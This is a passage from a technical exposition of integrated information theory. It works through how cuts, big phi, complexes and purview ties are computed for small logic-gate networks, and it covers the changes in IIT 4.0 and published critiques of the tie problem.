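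The 2021 measure uses the absolute value of the logarithm, so a mechanism can select as its effect a state whose probability it lowers. Barbosa and colleagues give an example and acknowledge that it may seem counterintuitive, but argue that a mechanism makes a difference whether it raises or lowers a probability. IIT 4.0 reversed this decision two years later. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, summarise the current version, which sets negative values of the logarithm to zero because a mechanism must make its effect more likely. If some partition leaves the selected state at least as probable as before, φ is now zero.

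The current version also chooses the MIP differently. It divides the loss under each partition by the largest loss that a partition of that kind could cause, and picks the partition with the lowest ratio. φ is then the undivided loss under that partition, so it is no longer always the smallest loss across all partitions. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi explain that without the division, the choice would favor partitions that cut fewer connections, because these tend to cause less loss.

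To measure the information a whole system specifies about its cause, Albantakis and colleagues calculate selectivity with Bayes' rule, reasoning backwards from the current state. But they calculate informativeness from forward probabilities, which measure how far the cause raises the probability of the current state. They note that the result is not strictly an intrinsic difference between two distributions. The uniqueness theorem therefore does not directly apply to it.

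In April 2026, *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* proposed another requirement, which applies to whole systems rather than to the φ of a mechanism. A system must provide itself with alternative states as well as specify one of them. *Intrinsic differentiation* measures the availability of alternatives. It equals −log p, where p is the probability of the cause or effect state that the system specifies. A system's integrated information cannot exceed its intrinsic differentiation.

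If a system's next state is certain, p is 1 and its intrinsic differentiation is zero. The network ABC goes from 100 to 001 with certainty, so its integrated information as a system would be zero under this proposal. The paper's simplest example is a single element that keeps its current state with probability p. The element scores zero when p is 1 (a perfect copy) or 0.5 (a fair coin), and it reaches its maximum of 0.427 when p is 0.744.

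The 2026 proposal requires some indeterminism, although grouping small elements into larger ones can produce it even if the finest level is deterministic. In the 2023 version of IIT 4.0, indeterminism could only reduce a system's intrinsic information. The argument for the requirement is that an experimenter can put a deterministic element into either state, but the element left to itself has only one possible future, so it cannot make a difference to itself. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, which defines causal power by interventions because what a system does when left alone reveals so little about how its parts affect one another.

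### From axioms to formulas

Both versions appeal to the same axiom, that experience exists for the subject itself, so it is unclear how much the axioms determine. The philosopher Tim Bayne examined the theory's axioms in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018). Barrett and Mediano cite him when they call it debatable that a system's consciousness depends on the grain of description with the highest Φ. The same doubt applies to each step in the definition of φ.

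The integration axiom, that an experience is irreducible to separate components, gives some support to comparing a whole with its parts and to a score of zero when they do not differ. Every distance in Tegmark's catalogue is zero in that case. The axiom contains nothing about uniform noise, the number of parts, or which distance to use, and it does not require taking the minimum over partitions and the maximum over purviews.

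Albantakis and colleagues justify the minimum and the maximum by two further principles. The principle of minimal existence holds that nothing exists more than the least it exists, which is why φ depends on the weakest link and on the weaker of cause and effect. The principle of maximal existence holds that what exists is what exists the most, which is why the theory selects the purview with the highest φ. They offer both principles as good explanations, not as evident from experience. They also defend the step from postulates to mathematics, like the postulates themselves, as an inference rather than a deduction.

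The 2021 theorem makes this inference easier to assess because anyone who accepts the three properties must accept the intrinsic difference, so critics can concentrate on the properties. But it is hard to judge the properties by introspection. Someone who sees a word as a single whole cannot tell from that experience whether adding a random binary element to a purview should halve a mechanism's φ, as it does with the intrinsic difference, or leave it unchanged, as it does with the EMD.

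## Directional cuts and big phi

Big phi (Φ) measures what changes when connections in a candidate system are broken, much as small phi does for a mechanism. IIT 3.0 partitions a mechanism by multiplying the repertoires of its parts, but it cuts a system by rewriting the rules of some elements and recomputing all the concepts of the resulting system. Φ is the distance between the conceptual structures of the original and cut systems, under the cut that changes the structure least.

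### Rewriting the elements' rules

A cut divides the candidate system into two parts, X and Y, and noises every connection from X to Y. The connections from Y to X, and those inside each part, keep working. Suppose X is in state x and Y is in state y. The elements of X keep their old rules. An element i of Y gets a new rule, which averages the old one over all the states that X could be in:

Pr_cut(s′i | x, y) = (1/N) × (sum of Pr(s′i | x\*, y) over all N states x\* of X)

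Multiplying the elements' probabilities then gives the full table of the cut system. Because the averaging over X is separate for each element of Y, two elements with the same noised input receive independent noise.

Papers differ in how they order the two parts of a cut. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* writes a cut as (M, M⊥) and noises the connections from the second part to the first. In their other 2020 paper, Tull and Kleiner write it as (C, C′) and noise the connections from the first part to the second. Anyone who carries a formula from one paper to the other has to swap the parts to keep the cut in the same direction.

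A system of n elements has 2^n − 2 cuts, because each element can go into X or Y and neither part may be empty, so ABC has six. Each of its elements sends signals to the other two, so every cut replaces two of the network's six connections with noise.

| Cut | New rules |
|---|---|
| A to BC | B is on with probability 1/2 if C was on, otherwise off. C is on with probability 1/2. |
| B to AC | A is on if C was on, otherwise with probability 1/2. C is on with probability 1/2. |
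| C to AB | A is on if B was on, otherwise with probability 1/2. B is on with probability 1/2 if A was on, otherwise off. |
| BC to A | A is on with probability 3/4. |
| AC to B | B is on with probability 1/4. |
| AB to C | C is on with probability 1/2. |

The last of these turns out to be the one that determines Φ. Here is its full table.

| State now (ABC) | A next | B next | Chance that C is on next | Next state (1/2 each) |
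|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 000 or 001 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 000 or 001 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 100 or 101 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 100 or 101 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 100 or 101 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 110 or 111 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 100 or 101 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 110 or 111 |

C is now equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the previous state, while A and B still respond to C as they did before. Randomizing one of C's inputs would have been enough to make C random, since an XOR gate with a random input has a random output.

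### Why cuts run one way

Oizumi and colleagues explain the direction of cuts by comparing a system to a company's board. What the directors say affects the typist who writes up their meetings, but if he can't give them any feedback, he isn't part of the board, and they can't know that he exists. The same goes for an employee who affects the board by printing its agenda but never hears back about it. IIT 3.0 therefore tests each division of the system by cutting it in one direction at a time and keeps the smaller loss, much as a concept's φ is the smaller of its cause and effect values.

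A *symmetric cut*, which Tull and Kleiner describe as the most straightforward kind, noises the connections in both directions at once. It can give a different result from a directional cut. Suppose A and B copy each other, C is an XOR gate with inputs from B and D, and D copies C. AB influences CD through the connection from B to C, but CD never influences AB. The system has three concepts, belonging to A, B and C. A directional cut from CD to AB noises no connections, so Φ is zero. A symmetric cut between the same two pairs noises the connection from B to C, which makes C's next state random and destroys its concept. Every other symmetric cut also destroys at least one concept. With symmetric cuts, Φ would therefore be positive (1/2, by the method explained below), and the four elements would count as integrated.

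A single element that receives input from a large system but sends none back can reduce the whole system's Φ to zero, however tightly the rest of it is connected. The rest of the system is also a candidate, and its own Φ doesn't depend on that element, so the rule excludes the element and leaves the rest intact.

This has a general consequence. A system is *strongly connected* if it is possible to get from any element to any other by following connections in their own direction. A system that is not strongly connected has a Φ of zero, and the proof takes a few lines:

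1. If the system is not strongly connected, it has some element u from which no path leads to some other element v.
2. Let R consist of u and every element that a path from u reaches. R contains u but not v, so R and the remaining elements form two non-empty parts.
3. No connection leads out of R. If one did, a path from u would reach its target, and the target would be in R.
4. The cut from R to the rest therefore noises nothing. The cut system is the same as the original, its concepts are the same, and the distance between the two structures is zero. Since Φ is the minimum over all cuts, Φ is zero.

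Mayner and colleagues use this result to save time in PyPhi, which discards such candidate systems without computing any concepts. The result also rules out most of the candidates in the six-element network ABCDEF. D receives no signals, E sends none, and F neither sends nor receives any, so any set of two or more elements that includes one of them has a Φ of zero. The theory's much-disputed conclusion that purely feed-forward systems are unconscious is based on this result.

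Strong connection is not sufficient for a positive Φ, though. Suppose two XOR gates each receive the current states of both. Neither gate alone has any effect, because the other gate's noise makes the next outputs random. The two together have an effect, but their causes are redundant, since both gates output whether the previous states differed, and disconnecting one of them loses nothing. The system has no concepts before or after either cut, so Φ is zero.

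### The extended earth mover's distance

Φ needs a distance between two sets of concepts. Oizumi and colleagues extend the EMD for this purpose. The ordinary EMD moves probability between states, whereas the extended version moves φ between concepts:

distance = minimum of the sum of g(i, j) × d(i, j)

Here g(i, j) is the amount of φ moved from concept i of the whole system to concept j of the cut system. The distance d(i, j) is the ordinary EMD between the two cause repertoires plus the EMD between the two effect repertoires, with all repertoires extended to the whole system. Any φ left over after filling the concepts of the cut system goes to the *null concept*, which consists of the unconstrained cause and effect repertoires. A concept that the cut destroys therefore contributes its φ times its distance from the null concept.

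The smallest example is a pair of elements, A and B, that copy each other. If A is on now, B was certainly on one step ago and will be on at the next step. Without this information, B would be on with probability 1/2 at each of those steps. The only way to partition A from its purview is to disconnect it from B, so A has a φ of 1/2 for its cause and 1/2 for its effect, and so does B. The mechanism AB adds nothing, because its repertoires are the products of A's and B's repertoires.

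The pair therefore has two concepts, each with a φ of 1/2. Each concept's cause repertoire is 1/2 away from the unconstrained cause repertoire, and its effect repertoire is 1/2 away from the unconstrained effect repertoire, so the concept is at a distance of 1 from the null concept. The cut from A to B makes B 0 or 1 with equal probability. A then has no effect and B has no cause, so both concepts disappear. Weighting each concept's distance from the null concept by its φ gives a total of (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1) = 1. The cut from B to A gives the same total, so Φ is 1.

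Suppose instead that each element copies the other correctly with probability q. The φ of each concept is then q − 1/2, its distance from the null concept is 2q − 1, and Φ is (2q − 1)². Lowering q from 1 to 0.9 reduces φ by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, but reduces Φ by more than a third, from 1 to 0.64. Φ falls faster because unreliable copying reduces both the amount of φ to be moved and the distance it is moved. φ and Φ are therefore not on the same scale, and it makes little sense to compare their sizes.

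### The Φ of ABC

In state 100, the network ABC has six concepts, one for every mechanism except AC. The cut from AB to C leaves the concepts of A and B unchanged. A's causes are B and C and its effect is on B, and the cut doesn't sever any of those connections. B's concept survives for the same reason. The other four depend on C having a cause or on A and B having a joint effect on C, so the cut destroys them. The table shows how much each lost concept adds to the total difference the cut makes, using the largest purview when several tie for the highest φ.

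| Lost concept | φ | Cause distance from null | Effect distance from null | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| AB | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| BC | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/12 |
| ABC | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/4 | 1 |

The total is 23/12, or about 1.92, the value Mayner and colleagues report. More than half comes from the concept ABC, which has the highest φ and the most specific repertoires. Adding up φ times distance from the null concept for all six concepts gives 2.11. Oizumi and colleagues call this sum the *conceptual information* of the system. Even the least damaging cut therefore destroys about nine tenths of this information.

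The same method gives the cost of the other five cuts.

| Cut | Concepts lost | Concepts that survive | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB to C | C, AB, BC, ABC | A and B, unchanged | 1.917 |
| BC to A | A, B, AB, BC, ABC | C, without its effect on A | 1.924 |
| AC to B | A, B, AB, BC, ABC | C, without its effect on B | 1.924 |
| C to AB | C, AB, BC, ABC | A and B, with less specific causes | 1.972 |
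| A to BC | A, C, AB, BC, ABC | B, with a less specific cause | 2.042 |
| B to AC | B, C, AB, BC, ABC | A, with a less specific cause | 2.042 |

The direction of a cut matters here even though the network has no one-way parts. When C is separated from AB, the distance is 1.917 in one direction and 1.972 in the other. The first three cuts differ by less than half of one percent, so a small change to the rules for measuring distance could easily change which cut is the MIP, though it would hardly change Φ.

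*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* uses a simpler distance. It compares each mechanism's repertoires before the cut only with the same mechanism's repertoires after it, multiplies the distance between them by the mechanism's φ before the cut, and adds up the results. For ABC this gives the same answers as the extended EMD, because each surviving concept is the best match for the same concept before the cut. But the two definitions are not equivalent. Oizumi and colleagues mention that a cut can make a concept lose φ as well as move or disappear. If a concept lost φ but kept its repertoires, the extended EMD would add a distance for moving the lost φ to the null concept, while the simpler formula would add nothing.

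### Cuts that create concepts

A cut can also add concepts, even though it only breaks connections. Consider four elements that are all on. X is an AND gate with inputs from P and Q. Y turns on when P and Q are in the same state. P is an AND gate with inputs from X and Y, and Q copies X. In the intact system, XY is not a concept. Because X is on, P and Q must both have been on, so Y's state adds no information about them.

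Cutting the connections from PY to QX stops X from receiving P's signal, so X being on now shows only that Q was on. Y still receives both signals, and Y being on shows that P and Q were in the same state. Together, X and Y show that both P and Q were on, which neither shows alone. The cause now has a φ of 1/2. The effect on P also has a φ of 1/2, because the cut doesn't affect P's inputs. XY has become a concept because the cut removed a redundancy.

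Mayner and colleagues therefore have PyPhi recompute every mechanism after every cut, including those that were reducible before. Users can switch this off if they assume that no new concepts appear. Such concepts are rare in many types of system, so the assumption often has little effect, but it could make Φ too high or too low. With another shortcut, which they call "cut one", PyPhi evaluates only the 2n cuts that separate a single element from the rest. This can miss the least damaging cut, so it gives an upper bound on Φ. For ABC it gives the exact value, because every cut of three elements separates one from the other two. For ten elements, it covers 20 of the 1,022 cuts.

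### From Φ to complexes

According to IIT, a system is conscious only if its Φ is positive and higher than the Φ of every system that overlaps it. In the network ABCDEF, most of the values needed for this comparison come from the copy pair.

| Candidate system | What remains of the rules | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| AB (C held off) | B can never turn on | 0 |
| AC (B held off) | A and C copy each other | 1 |
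| BC (A held on) | B copies C, and C takes the opposite of B's state | 1 |
| ABC | all three gates | 1.92 |
| Any larger set | not strongly connected | 0 |

ABC is the complex, so AC and BC do not count as conscious in their own right, although either would if it existed alone. Their Φ values are not parts of ABC's Φ, because each is a different system with different background conditions.

A large network can contain several complexes. Oizumi and colleagues embed ABC in a network of twelve elements, where ABC is the *major complex* and the pairs DE and FG are minor complexes with lower Φ. The five elements ABCDE are strongly connected and have a small positive Φ as a group, but they are not a complex because they overlap with ABC, which has a higher Φ. Oizumi and colleagues call this division into complexes *condensation*, and they predict that the human brain also contains one dominant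 complex. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* uses the current version of the theory to show that condensation can depend on noise. Its six example units form a single complex when they are fairly deterministic and break up into pairs when they become noisier.

The definition of a complex has two readings, which can give different results. Suppose system K overlaps L, and L overlaps M, but K and M have no elements in common. K, L and M have Φ values of 3, 2 and 1. On the 2014 definition, which Barrett and colleagues also use in their summary of the current theory, a complex must have a higher Φ value than every system that overlaps it. M is therefore not a complex, because L overlaps it and has a higher value. Marshall and colleagues instead select the system with the highest value, exclude everything that overlaps it, and repeat the search among the remaining systems. They select K first, which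 excludes L, and then select M. The elements of M are therefore conscious only on the second reading.

The second reading fits the theory better. Exclusion implies that L does not exist as an entity in its own right, so it is hard to see how L could prevent M from existing.

### Only two parts?

Several features of the cut are open to challenge, and IIT 4.0 changes some of them. One such feature is the restriction to two parts, since the integration axiom requires a system to be irreducible to its parts but doesn't specify how many.

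In version 4.0, a *directional partition* divides the system into two or more parts and cuts each part's inputs from the rest, its outputs to the rest, or both. A connection between parts is noised if its source's outputs or its target's inputs are cut. A three-part partition of ABC can noise all six connections at once, which no cut in IIT 3.0 does.

This would rarely have made a difference in IIT 3.0, which looks for the partition with the smallest loss. Noising more connections usually increases the loss, so a partition into many parts would seldom be the minimum. It matters in version 4.0 because the search divides each partition's loss by the largest loss that partition could cause, as it does for mechanisms. For systems, Marshall and colleagues prove that this largest loss equals the number of connections the partition could sever. In a system of ten elements, separating one from nine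 in one direction severs up to 9 connections, and separating five from five severs up to 25. The second partition can therefore be the minimum if its loss per connection is smaller.

Marshall and colleagues test the measure on systems of four noisy threshold units, in which stronger connections have more influence on whether a unit turns on. They compare each system's integrated information, φs, with the total information it specifies about its own cause and effect.

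| Connections | Minimum partition | φs | Share of total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ring with no weak point | Two pairs, both directions | 0.34 | 48% |
| Three strongly linked units and a loosely attached fourth, D | From D to the other three | 0.06 | 10% |
| Two strongly linked pairs with weak links between them | The two pairs, both directions | 0.15 | 21% |

The second and third systems have what Marshall and colleagues call a *fault line*, and φs is low because the minimum partition cuts along it. In the first and third systems, the minimum partition severs connections in both directions. Symmetric cuts are therefore allowed again, alongside directional ones. The strong-connectivity result still holds because a partition that severs no actual connection causes zero loss, and dividing that by the number of possible connections still gives zero.

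Version 4.0 also uses separate quantities to select the complex and to measure how conscious it is, whereas version 3.0 uses Φ for both. In 4.0, φs selects the complex. Albantakis and colleagues define the quantity of consciousness, still written Φ, as the sum of the φ values of the complex's *distinctions* (the successors of concepts) and of the relations between them. Version 4.0 drops the extended EMD because the partition no longer has to act on the whole conceptual structure. On the effect side, φs depends only on how far the partition lowers the probability of the single next state that the system specifies.

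This can change which link is weakest. ABC goes from 100 to 001 with certainty. The cut from AB to C lowers that probability to 1/2, a loss of 1 bit. The cut from AC to B lowers it only to 3/4, a loss of 0.42 bits, because B is an AND gate and would probably have stayed off anyway. By this measure the cut into B reduces the effect least, whereas in IIT 3.0 the cut into C makes the least difference. The IIT 3.0 measure depends on everything that B's inputs contribute to the concepts, while the newer measure depends on a single transition of the whole system.

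### Noise instead of silence

A cut replaces the signals sent through a connection with random noise, rather than removing the connection. When IIT cuts the connections from B and C to A, A remains an OR gate but receives random inputs, so it is on three quarters of the time. Φ therefore partly measures the effect of added noise, as well as the loss of influence.

Replacing a severed input with noise has two advantages over treating it as permanently off. First, the transition table doesn't specify what a missing signal looks like, and "off" is only a convention. In a circuit where a low voltage stands for 1, a dead wire would count as on. Second, treating the input as off can make the system's current state impossible. Suppose A and B copy each other and both are on. If we cut the connection from A to B and treat the lost signal as off, B can never be on, so the system's current state has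 no possible past and the analysis breaks down. With noise, the cut system can still enter any state that the intact system could, because averaging can't turn a positive probability into zero.

This is a good reason to use noise, but it doesn't show that the noise must be uniform. Noise that was on one time in ten would also keep every state possible. The latest revision, *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, still gives equal weight to all the states of a severed input.

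### Single elements

Oizumi and colleagues conclude that a single element cannot be a complex by definition, because it has no parts to cut. This seems to get the integration axiom backwards. If integration means being irreducible to parts, something without parts should satisfy it trivially. Excluding single elements also makes whether a system can be a complex depend on how its elements are chosen. The copy pair has a Φ of 1 when treated as two binary elements, but it is not a candidate when treated as one element with four states.

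Version 4.0 allows a single element to be a complex. In an eight-unit example by Marshall and colleagues, the unit F, which has a strong connection to itself and weak ones to the others, forms the complex with the highest φs, 0.49. A ring of five units forms a second complex with a φs of 0.12, and a noisy pair forms a third with 0.06. When the ring's units are added one at a time, the information that the group specifies about itself rises with each unit, but φs remains low until the fifth unit closes the ring. Before that, some partition always avoids cutting the strong connections.

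The 2026 paper states the principle outright. It calls a single element a *monad*, after Leibniz's term for a simple substance without parts, and treats all the intrinsic information of a monad as integrated. If the monad keeps its current state with probability p (above 1/2), then

φs = the smaller of p × log2(2p) and −log2(p)

The formula contains no partition. Its first term measures how strongly the monad specifies its next state, and its second is the intrinsic differentiation that the 2026 revision requires.

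Admitting monads adds a new kind of candidate complex, because IIT also allows several small elements to be treated as one large one. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* analyses two noisy units that behave roughly like AND gates. Each turns on with probability 1 − p if both were on, and with a probability close to p otherwise. The pair can also be treated as a single two-state element that is on only when both units are on. This single element has a higher φs than the two-unit system when p is between 0.096 and 0.5, and a lower φs when p is smaller. In IIT 3.0, the single element could not have been a complex.

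## Ties that leave phi without a unique value

The definitions in IIT 3.0 treat a mechanism's core cause and core effect as unique. Each search over purviews compares a finite list of φ values, so a highest value always exists, but several purviews can share it.

If two partitions of the same purview tie for the least damage, it doesn't matter which one we call the MIP, because the rest of the calculation uses only the value of φ. A tie between purviews does matter, because a concept includes the winning repertoire as well as its φ, and different purviews usually have different repertoires.

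### The ties in ABC

Krohn and Ostwald found such a tie in the network ABC. A is an OR gate with inputs from B and C, and it is on.

| Past purview | Cause repertoire of A | After the least damaging partition | φ | Distance from unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | off 1/3, on 2/3 | off 1/2, on 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| C | off 1/3, on 2/3 | off 1/2, on 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| BC | 10, 01 and 11: 1/3 each | 10 and 11: 1/3 each; 00 and 01: 1/6 each | 1/6 | 1/3 |

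When the purview is B, C is treated as noise. A was certain to turn on if B was on and had a 1/2 chance if B was off, so the odds that B was on are 2 to 1. Disconnecting A from B makes the odds even, which moves 1/6 of the probability. The calculation for C is the same. When the purview is BC, disconnecting C leaves B on with probability 2/3 but makes C random, which moves 1/6 of the probability from 01 to 00. Disconnecting B instead also moves 1/6. B, C and BC are therefore equally good core causes of A.

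Three more of the network's six concepts have ties.

| Mechanism | Side | Tied purviews | φ on that side | Distances from unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cause | B, C, BC | 1/6 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 |
| B | cause | A, C, AC | 1/6 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 |
| C | effect | A, B, AB | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| AB | cause | AC, BC, ABC | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

With three options for each of four concepts, the network has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible conceptual structures. The published Φ of 1.92 comes from always taking the largest purview. If we always take one of the smaller ones instead, Φ falls to 1.74. The least damaging cut, which was the cut from AB to C, also changes. It becomes the cut from BC to A if C's core effect is B, or from AC to B if C's core effect is A, because that cut leaves C's concept unchanged.

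### Eighty-three values for two gates

Ties can decide whether Φ is zero, not just whether it is 1.92 or 1.74. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, show this with an AND gate, A, and an OR gate, B. Both gates are off, and each takes input from itself and the other.

PyPhi-Spectrum, a modified version of PyPhi, follows every option when purviews tie. For each cut, it compares every possible structure of the intact system with every possible structure of the cut system. It then keeps every distance that could be the smallest across the cuts. For these two gates it finds 83 values of Φ, while PyPhi returns a single value, 0.09.

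The concept of A, for example, has a φ of 1/6, and its three possible purviews (A, B and AB) tie for both cause and effect. If AB is the purview on both sides, the φ-weighted distance from the concept to the null concept is 1/6 × (1/3 + 1/2) = 5/36. If A is the purview on both sides, the distance is 1/6 × (1/6 + 1/4) = 5/72, half as much.

One of the 83 values is zero. The ties permit each gate's core cause to be its own previous state and its core effect to be its own next state. A cut between the gates then leaves each gate's connection to itself in place, so neither concept changes and Φ is zero. If the purview is instead AB wherever AB ties for first place, the loss from the cut from B to A is 13/144, which rounds to PyPhi's value of 0.09. The definitions alone therefore allow the same two gates in the same state to count as either conscious or unconscious.

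The figure of 83 is somewhat too high. PyPhi-Spectrum can pick one tied purview before a cut and another after it, so a concept can count as changed even when the cut did not affect it. Requiring the same choice before and after would shorten the list of values, but it would still include both 0 and 0.09.

According to Hanson and Walker, the possible Φ values for a system of two binary elements typically span about half a bit. They tried every pair of rules in every starting state and found that the highest Φ any such system can reach is 1.5.

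### Published values

Hanson and Walker ran the same analysis on ten systems, nearly all from published work and all small enough for the computation to finish.

| System | Elements | Φ from PyPhi | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two elements copying each other | 2 | 1.00 | one |
| AND and OR gates | 2 | 0.09 | 83, including zero |
| Fission yeast cell cycle (part) | 3 | 0.09 | 244, from 0 to 0.83 |
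| Four noisy AND gates | 4 | 0.11 | several, including zero |
| ABC | 3 | 1.92 | several, all positive |
| Three-bit counter | 3 | 1.72 | several, all positive |
| Virus and host cell, reduced model | 3 | 0.44 | several, all positive |
| Virus and host cell, full model | 5 | 0.31 | several, all positive |
| p53 and Mdm2, binary version | 4 | 0.22 | several, all positive |
| Majority, OR and two AND gates | 4 | 0.66 | several, all positive |

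Only the copy pair has a unique Φ, and three of the ten systems have both zero and positive values. The yeast result matters most for how people have used the theory. A 2017 study identified three integrated subsystems in a model of the yeast cell cycle and related their integration to the cell's autonomy. The table includes the smallest of the three. If its Φ is zero, it is not integrated, and the study's account of integration and autonomy does not apply to it.

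Most of these systems consist of logic gates that treat their inputs alike, so we would expect more ties than in a random sample. A system's size does not reliably predict its number of ties, since some three-element systems have thousands of possible structures and others have only a few.

### Why exclusion needs a single winner

Ties are a problem because the exclusion postulate allows each mechanism only one cause and one effect. Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, questions this limit. Oizumi and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, but Moon points out that the razor rules out only unnecessary causes, so a mechanism could still have two.

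Moon offers a better argument that each mechanism must have a single repertoire. Suppose a mechanism contributes to Mary's visual field through two repertoires, one producing red and the other blue. Part of her visual field would then be red and blue at once, which the exclusion axiom rules out. The two colors could not merge into purple, because in IIT integration takes place among mechanisms, not within one. If the mechanism instead contributed to two separate experiences, those experiences would overlap, which the axiom also forbids.

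IIT 3.0 selects the repertoire with the highest φ, but more than one repertoire can have that value. In a tie, both the level and the quality of consciousness are undetermined, a problem that Moon says "shakes IIT to the ground".

The mathematicians Tull and Kleiner similarly call the algorithm "not even well-defined", because it relies on core purviews being unique, which is not guaranteed. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* adds that the quantum version has the same defect.

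### Rules for breaking ties

When purviews tie on φ, Oizumi and colleagues choose the largest, arguing that it specifies information about more elements for the same φ. Tononi had proposed this rule in 2012. In a footnote that Moon quotes, he added that if purviews of the same size tie, only one is realised as a concept, "although which one is indeterminate". In such cases PyPhi takes the first purview on its list, so its result can depend on the order in which a user enters the elements.

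The largest-purview rule gave a single value for all ten systems in the table. Hanson and Walker attribute this to the many two-input gates, whose tied purviews are almost always two single elements and the pair they form. Their counterexample is a system of three majority gates, all off, each taking input from all three. For any mechanism of two gates, three different pairs tie as the cause, each with a φ of 1/6. The purview of all three gates has a φ of zero, so no single purview is the largest of those tied.

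Krohn and Ostwald prefer the smallest purview, because they think Occam's razor favours fewer causes. In their own example, this rule still leaves B and C tied as the cause of A. It is also debatable whether BC is two causes or one cause with two parts. The postulates don't imply a preference for either the smallest or the largest purview.

Krohn and Ostwald also propose redefining Φ as the sum of the concepts' φ values before the cut minus the sum after it. Ties no longer matter, because this formula doesn't compare repertoires. The φ values in ABC add up to 5/3, and the concepts that remain after the cut from AB to C contribute 1/3, so Φ is 4/3 whichever purviews we choose. But Φ no longer reflects changes in what a concept specifies. In the AND and OR system, either cut leaves A with a φ of 1/6 and B with a φ of 1/4, so Φ is zero even though the cuts remove real influences.

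Moon's own rule is to discard all the tied repertoires. Suppose a mechanism has two past purviews, AB and CD, that both give it a φ of 3. If we eliminate AB, CD still gives a φ of 3, so AB makes no difference from the system's perspective. The same goes for CD. In IIT, what makes no difference doesn't exist, so neither purview can supply the core cause. The core cause is instead the repertoire with the next highest φ that isn't tied.

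This rule always gives a definite answer and uses the theory's own idea of existence. But each tied purview is dispensable only while the other remains. Eliminating both would make a difference, so it is odd to conclude that neither exists. The rule also has odd results. Every purview in the AND and OR system ties with the others, so no concepts remain and Φ is zero. ABC would lose four of its six concepts. Cutting the connections from C to A and B would then give A a concept it had lacked, because B would be its only remaining cause.

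*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* defines the core as the empty system if the maximum "does not exist". This convention doesn't literally apply to ties, because a highest value always exists among finitely many purviews. If we extended it to ties, tied mechanisms would have no concept, as under Moon's rule but without the search for a next-best repertoire. Kleiner and Tull list the problem of ties as open and suggest that category theory, which has standard ways of defining an object uniquely, might help.

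IIT 4.0 has explicit rules for ties between whole systems. According to Marshall and colleagues, if two overlapping systems tie for the highest φs, neither is definite, so they exclude each other and the search continues without them. In ABC, for example, the pairs AC and BC share C, and both have a Φ of 1 in version 3.0. If ABC's Φ were below 1, neither pair would be a complex under this rule, but if one pair's Φ were slightly higher, that pair would be conscious. Moon and Pae raise the possibility of the same kind of tie between systems at different scales, such as a few neurons in the visual cortex and a large part of the cortex and thalamus.

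Marshall and colleagues treat ties between cause or effect states differently. They choose the state that gives the higher φs, and if the values are equal, they leave the tie unresolved because it doesn't affect which systems are complexes. In one of their examples, two of four units follow the same rule, so two previous states tie as the system's cause, and both lead to the same φs. This approach is sensible for finding complexes, but the quantity of consciousness in version 4.0 also depends on the purviews of a complex's distinctions, and these rules don't resolve ties between purviews.

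### Noisy and unequal connections

Equal noise does not resolve ties, although Moon suggests that noise might do so in real systems. If the OR gate A gives the wrong output one time in ten whatever its inputs, φ falls from 0.167 to 0.143 for all three purviews, so they remain tied. The four noisy AND gates in Hanson and Walker's list also have many possible values.

Unequal connections break this tie. Suppose B always turns A on, but C alone does so only nine times in ten. The φ of A's cause is then 0.19 over B and 0.16 over both C and BC, so B is the unique core cause. If C were the stronger input, the core cause would be C. As long as neither input ever makes A less likely to turn on, the φ over BC equals the smaller of the values for B and C, so BC can tie for the highest φ but never exceed both. The largest-purview rule therefore selects BC in a tie, even though the slightest difference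 between the inputs would rule it out.

Other ties survive both noise and inequality, because φ depends only on the weakest link. Suppose elements P and Q are both on and influence only X, Y and Z, with these probabilities of turning on:

| P and Q | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Only one on | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both off | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With random inputs, X turns on with probability 0.60, so disconnecting it from P and Q changes its probability by 0.30. This disconnection is the least damaging partition for XY, XZ and XYZ, so all three have an effect φ of 0.30. X alone has 0.25, and YZ has 0.21. Small changes to the table may change the shared value, but they cannot break the tie. The choice of purview still matters, because the distance from the unconstrained repertoire is 0.63 for XY and 0.98 for XYZ.

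This kind of tie depends on a partition that removes X while leaving the mechanism PQ intact. Barbosa and colleagues later introduced a rule that forbids such partitions. Under that rule, XYZ has a φ of 0.46, higher than that of XY or XZ, even with the EMD. The rule also breaks the tie between B, C and BC as causes of A, in favour of BC. But it can create new ties. For example, the mechanism ABC would have an effect φ of 1/2 over both AC and ABC.

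Hanson and Walker argue that ties become more common as systems grow because the number of purviews grows faster than the number of possible φ values, but their counts are wrong. A system of n elements has 2^n − 1 purviews, not the n! they assume. They also estimate that n equal units of probability can be spread over n states in at most n² ways, which would be 64 for eight states, but the correct number is 6,435. Their argument therefore doesn't show that large systems must have ties. How often ties occur in networks with many noisy, unequal connections remains an open question.

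## Uniform noise, discrete time and real physical systems

IIT 3.0 treats all possible states as equally likely wherever a state is unspecified. It uses this uniform distribution as the prior for past states and as the noise for cut connections. The rule is simple to apply to three logic gates, but real physical systems have states that vary continuously, and their behaviour may depend on their history as well as their present state.

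### For and against equal weights

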